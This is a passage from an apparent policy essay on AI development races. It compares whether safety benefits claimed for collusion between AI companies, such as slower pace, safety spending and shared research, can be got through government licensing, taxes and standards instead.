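| One company and a public developer | 23% | 19% |

If the government adds the public developer to the race, the companies speed up, and the public developer wins only about one time in eight. If it instead takes over one of the two licences, the remaining company faces a slower rival and slows down too. The government would have to keep its own developer cautious, which may be difficult if the government sees AI as a contest with China.

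### Which benefits need collusion

None of the safety benefits claimed for collusion requires companies to fix prices. Most don't require any agreement between companies, if an authority is able and willing to act.

| Claimed benefit | How to get it without collusion | What collusion could add |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | A limit on training runs or a compulsory wait before using new models | Restraint when the government will not impose it |
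| Minimum safety standard | A condition of the licence | Quicker changes by people who know the technology |
| Money for safety work | Required spending, or grants paid for by licence auctions | More profit, which companies may spend on something else |
| A licence worth protecting | Certain withdrawal after serious violations, and bonds | A more valuable licence, at customers' expense |
| Shared safety research | Joint testing and research ventures under existing law | Little |
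| A smaller prize for winning | A tax on the leader's extra profit | Direct profit-sharing between rivals |

The first row is the most important exception. If a dangerous capability appears when no government authority exists, or when the existing one refuses to act, an agreement between the companies may be the only way to slow them all down. That argument supports a temporary pact on pace, with outside evaluators and a published end date, but it does not justify coordinating prices.
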